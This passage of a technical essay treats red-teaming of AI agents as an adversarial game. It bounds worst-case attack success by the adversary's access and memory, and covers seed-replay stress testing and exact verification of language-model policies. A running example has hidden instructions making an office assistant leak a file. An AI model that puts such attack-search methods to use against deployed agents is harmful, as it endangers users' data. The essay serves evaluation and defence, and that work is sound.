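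These results are for discounted rewards and finitely many states and actions. The second row also requires the set of packages to contain all its blends. When the agent is memoryless, the two kinds of adversary give the same result in every row, which is consistent with the result for a frozen memoryless agent.

A game with two buttons shows how they can differ. One button earns a point and the other loses one, and the adversary decides which is which. The agent presses a button on every second turn. A memoryless adversary that cannot randomize has to make the same choice every time, so the agent can press a button at random, see whether it wins, and press the winning one from then on. The first press earns 0 on average and every later press earns a point, so the expected discounted total is γ³/(1 − γ²), or about 3.8 when γ = 0.9.

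An adversary with a step counter can change the winning button between presses and always penalise whichever button the agent is more likely to choose, which holds the agent to 0. A memoryless adversary that can blend also holds the agent to 0, by making each button win half the time.

The memoryless adversary without blends does badly because the agent can learn its choice and exploit it. Wang and colleagues show that an agent can do this if it can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. The agent explores for about 1/√(1 − γ) turns and then acts on what it has found. With γ = 0.9999, it explores for about 100 turns, while rewards over roughly the next 10,000 turns still matter. As γ approaches 1, the agent's average reward per turn approaches the best possible against such an adversary.

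Many published training methods assume a memoryless adversary but use equations derived for an adversary with a step counter. This mismatch is harmless when the adversary can choose separately for each state and action, because all three kinds of adversary then give the same value. With packages, the mismatch can be an error, and the agent may come to depend on the environment never changing its behaviour.

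### Agents that keep learning

Some agents keep learning after release, and developers retrain others on records of past attacks. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study a learner that can change its decision rule between games and an opponent that reacts to the rules the learner has used so far. Within a game, both sides look only at the current state and the turn number, so anything else the opponent remembers comes from earlier games.

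*Policy regret* is how much less the learner earns than it would have earned by using the best single rule throughout, given how the opponent would have reacted to that rule. If the opponent's memory is unlimited, this regret can grow in proportion to the number of games, whatever the learner does. The proof uses an opponent that remembers the learner's rule from the first game, so the learner cannot undo a bad start.

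Limiting the opponent's memory is not enough to make learning practical. An opponent that responds only to the learner's current rule, and always in the same way, can still keep the regret growing until the learner has played about as many games as there are rules. With two actions, four states and games of five turns, there are about a million deterministic rules. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give efficient learning methods for opponents that have limited memory and also respond similarly to similar rules. With these methods, regret grows with the square root of the number of games, so the average regret per game shrinks towards zero.

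The agent's weights w play the same role as its internal memory m. They affect how the agent behaves, and after an update they depend on what the adversary did earlier. The state therefore has to be the triple (s, m, w), and the transition probabilities have to include the update. If the adversary sees this state and the theorem's other conditions hold, a memoryless strategy on the triples is optimal. A test that holds w fixed covers the agent only at those weights.

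Suppose the office assistant now stays wary all day, whatever messages it receives, and the company retrains it every night. If the day's log contains only routine requests, retraining produces the trusting version from the earlier example. Otherwise the assistant stays wary. The adversary has two days, can send many messages on each, and can use a new address on the second.

A test of the first day's version correctly gives a worst-case attack success probability of 0.4. If the weights never changed, attacking on both days would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. But an adversary that sends only routine requests on the first day faces the trusting version on the second, and succeeds with probability 0.8. To find this attack, the tester has to run the overnight retraining as part of the test.

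## How can a tester bound the worst case from both sides?

For any fixed version of an agent, V_mem ≤ V_hist ≤ V_full. A tester who cannot compute V_hist may therefore be able to bound it between two numbers that are easier to obtain.

### Why the order holds

The first inequality is immediate, because an adversary with a history can ignore everything except its latest observation.

The second inequality, V_hist ≤ V_full, holds because an adversary that sees the full product state can simulate any outsider. It may not receive the signals the outsider relies on, such as the agent's tone, but it can generate them. After each turn it knows the action a and the new state s′, so it can draw a signal o with probability O(o | a, s′), add it to a simulated history, and send whatever the outsider would send after that history. States, signals and messages then have the same joint probabilities as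 in the outsider's run, so the agent fails equally often.

This imitator needs memory to keep track of its imaginary history. But it sees the full state of a finite MDP and its goal is plain reachability, so by the theorem some memoryless strategy on the product states does at least as well. An optimal memoryless adversary with a full view therefore bounds every adversary that sees less, however much it remembers. The tester doesn't have to model what real attackers see, store or know about the agent, because V_full bounds all their strategies.

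Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, use the same reasoning to order classes of strategies, because a class that contains another cannot do worse than it. Some pairs, such as adversaries with a step counter and adversaries with a finite memory, can't be ordered this way because neither class contains the other.

V_full can also be far too high. Suppose an agent secretly picks one of four code words at random and hands over a file if the adversary's only message contains the right one. Then V_hist is 0.25 and V_full is 1. A hint that narrows the choice to two words gives 0.5, which is still an upper bound on V_hist because the adversary can ignore the hint. *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Zhang and Liu, uses such hints to simplify hard problems. An imaginary oracle tells the decision-maker which region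 the hidden state is in, and smaller regions make the problem easier to solve but the approximation worse.

### Which side a test result lies on

Let F(σ) be the probability that the frozen agent fails against a particular strategy σ. The worst case for any class that contains σ is at least F(σ). The agent's failure probability against a trained adversary is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case, even if the adversary reads the agent's hidden reasoning and has trained for a month.

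| Result | For V_mem | For V_hist | For V_full |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(σ) for one memoryless adversary | lower bound | lower bound | lower bound |
| F(σ) for one adversary that uses its history | neither | lower bound | lower bound |
| F(σ) for one adversary with full access | neither | neither | lower bound |
| Exact V_full, or a certified upper bound on it | upper bound | upper bound | upper bound |

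The third row is easy to misread because extra access guarantees an upper bound for outsiders only if the search has found the best full-access strategy. In the three-probe test, V_hist was 0.896 and V_full was 1, so a full-access adversary could score 0.85 after poor training or 0.95 after good training. The first score is below V_hist and the second is above it, but a tester who does not know V_hist cannot tell on which side a score falls.

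An upper bound requires an exact solution or a certificate like those that Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues added to Storm. These certificates assign each state a value that no action raises on average. A neural network trained to predict the risk of failure can supply candidate values, but someone still has to check them for every state and action.

Small errors in the candidate values are tolerable in a short test. If no action raises the listed value by more than ε on average, the worst case over N turns is at most the starting value plus Nε. With a starting value of 0.05, ε = 0.001 and 20 turns, the bound is 0.07. Checking a random sample of states is not enough, because a single unchecked state might have a listed value of 0 and a true value of 1.

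### Four reasons why a measured rate falls short

Let F̂ be the share of test runs in which a memoryless adversary σ succeeds. Its distance from V_full splits into four parts:

V_full − F̂ = (V_full − V_hist) + (V_hist − V_mem) + (V_mem − F(σ)) + (F(σ) − F̂).

The parts, from left to right, come from too little access, too little memory, incomplete search and sampling noise. The first three are never negative, while noise can be positive or negative. For example, in the three-probe test a poor search might return an adversary that follows the latest reply two-thirds of the time and guesses the rest of the time, which succeeds with probability 0.7. If it wins 66 of 100 runs, the total shortfall of 0.34 consists of 0.104 for access, 0.096 for memory, 0.1 for search and 0.04 for noise.

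Testing without access to the agent's memory is an error only if the real attacker would have that access. A developer worried about an insider who can read the memory needs V_full. For an outside attacker, the target is V_hist, and the test adversary needs only an outsider's view.

A tester can find out how much memory matters by running the adversary with and without its history under the same budget, as Jain and colleagues did. The comparison is fair only if the search works equally well for both versions. An adversary with a history has more strategies to search through, so it may end up with a worse one than the memoryless version does.

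Search error is the hardest part to measure. When the adversary's success rate stops rising during training, the adversary may be optimal, or it may have a mediocre strategy that no small change improves. A tester can partly check the search by planting a known weakness in a copy of the agent and seeing whether the search finds it. If the search misses the planted weakness, the tester should not rely on its failure to find others. If the search finds it, that is evidence only that it can find similar weaknesses.

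Repeating the same attack reduces only the sampling noise. If an adversary's true success rate is p, it fails 300 independent times in a row with probability (1 − p)^300. This equals 0.05 when p is 0.00994, so zero successes in 300 runs put an upper bound of about 1% on that adversary's rate, with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a success. These bounds apply only to the adversary tested.

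Choosing the adversary with the highest measured success rate can overestimate the worst case. Suppose 20 adversaries each have a true success rate of 10% and the tester runs each one 50 times. With probability 0.70, the best-scoring adversary succeeds at least 9 times (18%). Testing the chosen adversary on new runs avoids this error. If it succeeds in 30 of 100 new runs, its true success rate is at least 22% with 95% confidence. The worst-case rate for any class containing that adversary is then also at least 22%, with the same confidence.

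### Replaying random seeds to revisit a hidden state

Engineers who test aircraft software also face agents with hidden memory. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only a compiled program whose internal state they could not see.

They worked around this by controlling the simulator's random numbers, which come from a pseudorandom generator. The generator's output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the *seed*. The adversary sets a new seed at every time step. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the list of seeds so far identifies the hidden state, and the adversary can return to that state by restarting the simulator and replaying the list. In the aircraft tests, the seeds determined how the pilots flew when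 they were not following an instruction.

The search builds a tree of seed lists. Each round goes as follows:

1. Reset the simulator and start from the empty list.
2. At a list that the search has visited N times, try a new random seed if it has tried fewer than k · N^α seeds there. With Lee and colleagues' settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, this allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits. Otherwise, choose the seed x with the highest value of Q(x) + c · √(log N / N(x)), where Q(x) is the average score that followed x and N(x) is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term favours seeds with few trials, and the constant c sets its weight.
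3. Advance the simulator by one step with that seed, and repeat from step 2 until the list is one that the tree does not yet contain.
4. Add the new list to the tree and finish the run with random seeds.
5. Score the run, update the averages along its path through the tree, and save the run if it is the best so far.

A run's score is the sum of the logarithms of the likelihoods of its random events, plus a bonus if the run ends in a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so the highest-scoring failure is the one with the most likely sequence of events. If a run doesn't end in a failure, its score is reduced by the smallest distance between the aircraft, which helps the search distinguish a near miss from a wide one.

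The search ran 2,000 rounds on each of 100 simulated encounters and found 18 that ended with the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In one of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the first pilot received an instruction but before that pilot reacted to it. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether such a failure was impossible in the other 82 encounters or the search missed it.

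### Why a likely path is not a failure probability

In the office assistant's most likely failing run, a routine request opens the file, with probability 0.3, and then a hidden instruction works, with probability 0.2, so the run has probability 0.06. The worst-case failure probability is 0.4 because it also includes all the longer runs that end in a leak.

Ranking agents by their most likely failure can put them in the wrong order. An agent with a single failing path of probability 0.01 ranks as worse than one with 1,000 failing paths of probability 0.0001 each, although the second fails ten times as often. In the aircraft tests, the random quantities were continuous, so the likelihoods are densities. One near collision had a density of 5.3 × 10^−18. This number can be used to compare it with other failures in the same model, but it is not the probability of the near collision.

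The share of search runs that fail is not a lower bound on V_full, because the search chooses the agent's random seeds and therefore its responses. An ordinary adversary chooses only its messages and has to accept the agent's random response. Against the office assistant, an adversary that chooses the seeds could make every hidden instruction work. A failure found this way still proves that failure is possible.

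*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), methods that search for failures tend to converge on a single one and leave the rest unexplored. Estimating the failure probability first works better. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that a good estimate also yields examples of failures and the most likely one.

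*Importance sampling* is the usual way to estimate the probability of rare failures. The tester makes dangerous events more common and gives each failing run less weight to compensate. If an event has probability 0.001 and the tester makes it happen in half of the runs, each failing run that contains it counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. The average over all runs estimates the true failure probability, but only for one fixed adversary or distribution of circumstances, so the tester still has to search for the worst adversary.

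### When a record of past actions replaces access

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. One version, a tree search, used the list of past seeds as its state, as in the aircraft tests. The other, a neural network without memory, needed to see the positions and speeds in the simulator, but it found collisions that were more probable than those the tree search found, and it used fewer simulation steps.

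*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed the need for that access by giving the adversary's neural network a memory. This recurrent adversary receives only the starting positions and speeds and its own previous action. These inputs are enough because the adversary controls all the randomness and the car responds deterministically, so the start and the past actions determine everything else, including any hidden memory in the car's software.

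A tester who runs an open-weight language model can use the same idea by fixing the model's random seeds and restoring its files and tools, provided the software then produces identical output. After replaying a run up to turn 8, the tester can switch to fresh seeds and compare several messages from the same hidden state. The results help estimate V_full, but they do not show that an outsider could exploit the best message, because an outsider may not know that the agent is in that state. The method does not work with a hosted model whose hidden reasoning the tester cannot control.

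### Building the reachable states one by one

For a small enough task, a tester can calculate the failure probability instead of estimating it from sampled runs. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) do this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* for language models that choose actions in simple games. Their program describes the starting state in a prompt, reads an action from the model's answer, and looks up which states can follow. It repeats this for each new state until none are left, and the model checker Storm then computes the probability of failure.

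One query per state is enough under two assumptions: the model is memoryless, because each prompt describes only the current state, and it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because the random seeds are fixed. The exact result does not carry over to a deployed agent that samples its answers at random.

The largest model in the experiments had 691 states and 1,899 transitions. It came from a toy stock market in which Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) went bankrupt with probability 0.15. The calculation took about 11 minutes, while DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion parameters) did not finish the same task within five hours. Waiting for the language model's answers takes most of the time.

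In another game, the player crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid and must not fall into the water. Four of the five language models fell in with probability 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for a player trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but it never completed the task either, because it could reach only four states and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven squares.

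These figures are not worst cases, because the finished model contains no choices for an adversary. To compute a worst case, a tester could query the language model once for every combination of state and adversary message and leave the choice of message open. With 691 states and five messages, this takes 3,455 queries, or about an hour at the speed of the stock market example. There are far more states if the agent reads the whole conversation. With five possible messages on each of ten turns, the tester would need about 12 million queries even if the agent answers deterministically, which would take 141 days at one query per second.

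A tester can bound V_full from both sides by exploring only some of the states. Andriushchenko and colleagues list partial exploration among the approaches that combine exact calculation with sampling. Counting every unexplored state as safe gives a lower bound, and counting each one as a failure gives an upper bound. The gap is at most the highest probability with which any adversary can reach an unexplored state. Suppose a tester explores replies that make up at least 99.9% of the probability after every message. In a 20-turn test, a run leaves the explored states with probability at most 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, so the bounds are at most about 0.02 apart. The bounds cover only the messages on the tester's list, and an attacker may think of others.

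### Using a summary instead of the full history

Sometimes a short summary of the history contains everything a player needs. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a machine that wears out unseen between inspections. Its operator needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then. The paper calls such a summary an *information state*. It must predict the immediate reward and the next summary as well as the full history does, so a player who uses only the summary can do as well as one who uses the full history.

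They also work out the loss when these predictions are slightly wrong. For a test of N turns, suppose that the following holds after every history and for every message the adversary might send:

- the summary gives the probability of failure on the current turn with an error of at most ε;
- it predicts its own next value well enough that no event has a predicted probability more than η away from the true one.

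If the adversary updates its summary using only the latest message and reply, predicting the reply this accurately is enough for the second condition. (Subramanian and colleagues measure prediction error by a distance δ, which is twice η.) Let V̂ be the worst-case failure probability that the tester calculates from the summary's predictions, and suppose that all the calculated probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Then V̂ differs from V_hist by at most

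α = Nε + (N − 1)η.

The proof works backwards from the last turn, where the only possible error is ε. Each earlier turn adds another ε for an immediate failure and η for a wrong prediction of what comes next.

With 20 turns and both errors at most 0.001, α is 0.020 + 0.019 = 0.039. If the calculation gives V̂ = 0.30, V_hist lies between 0.261 and 0.339. An adversary that follows the calculated strategy succeeds against the real agent with probability at least 0.261, which falls short of V_hist by at most 2α = 0.078. The bound is 2α because V_hist can be α above V̂ while the strategy's true success probability is α below it.

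The errors add up over time, so with 200 turns α is 0.399 and the bound is almost useless. Sinha and Mahajan give a similar bound for tests that have no turn limit and give later failures less weight. With a discount factor γ, the loss is at most 2(ε + γη)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.95 and the same errors, this is again 0.078.

A summary that predicts well only on average does not satisfy the conditions, because an adversary can steer towards the histories where the summary predicts badly. For the agent that fails only after ten messages that alternate between A and B, a summary that always predicts safety is wrong in one of 1,024 runs with random messages, yet the worst-case failure probability is 1. A tester who has checked the predictions only on logs of past conversations therefore has no upper bound on the worst case.

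Approximate summaries can still improve the search for an adversary. Sinha and Mahajan report that recurrent networks did significantly better in larger and more complicated grid worlds when they were trained to make these predictions as well as to earn rewards. An adversary trained this way might raise the lower bound even when nobody can certify the errors.

*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) covers cases where the tester has no reliable probabilities. It uses sets of possible outcomes instead and proves a bound on the loss. Its reinforcement-learning example is a toy problem, and the paper leaves realistic systems to future work.

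### What a test report should state

Readers can place a failure rate relative to V_mem, V_hist or V_full only if they know how the tester obtained it. For a test of the office assistant, the necessary details might look like this:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| What the adversary saw | the assistant's replies, but not its hidden reasoning |
| What it remembered | the current conversation, but nothing from earlier runs |
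| Whether it could reset the agent | no, each run was a single conversation |
| Its budget | 10 turns per run, 50,000 training runs, 100 new runs for the final score |
| Which side the figure lies on | a lower bound on V_hist for 10-turn conversations |

The reset changes the event being measured. An adversary that can start a fresh session after each refusal has several chances, and one that can rewind a conversation to just before a mistake has a power that most real attackers lack. The success rate with rewinding may be higher than V_hist for ordinary conversations, so it is not a lower bound on V_hist.

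The training budget affects search error and the scoring budget affects sampling noise, so they need separate entries. If this adversary never succeeds in its 100 scoring runs, the lower bound on V_hist is zero.
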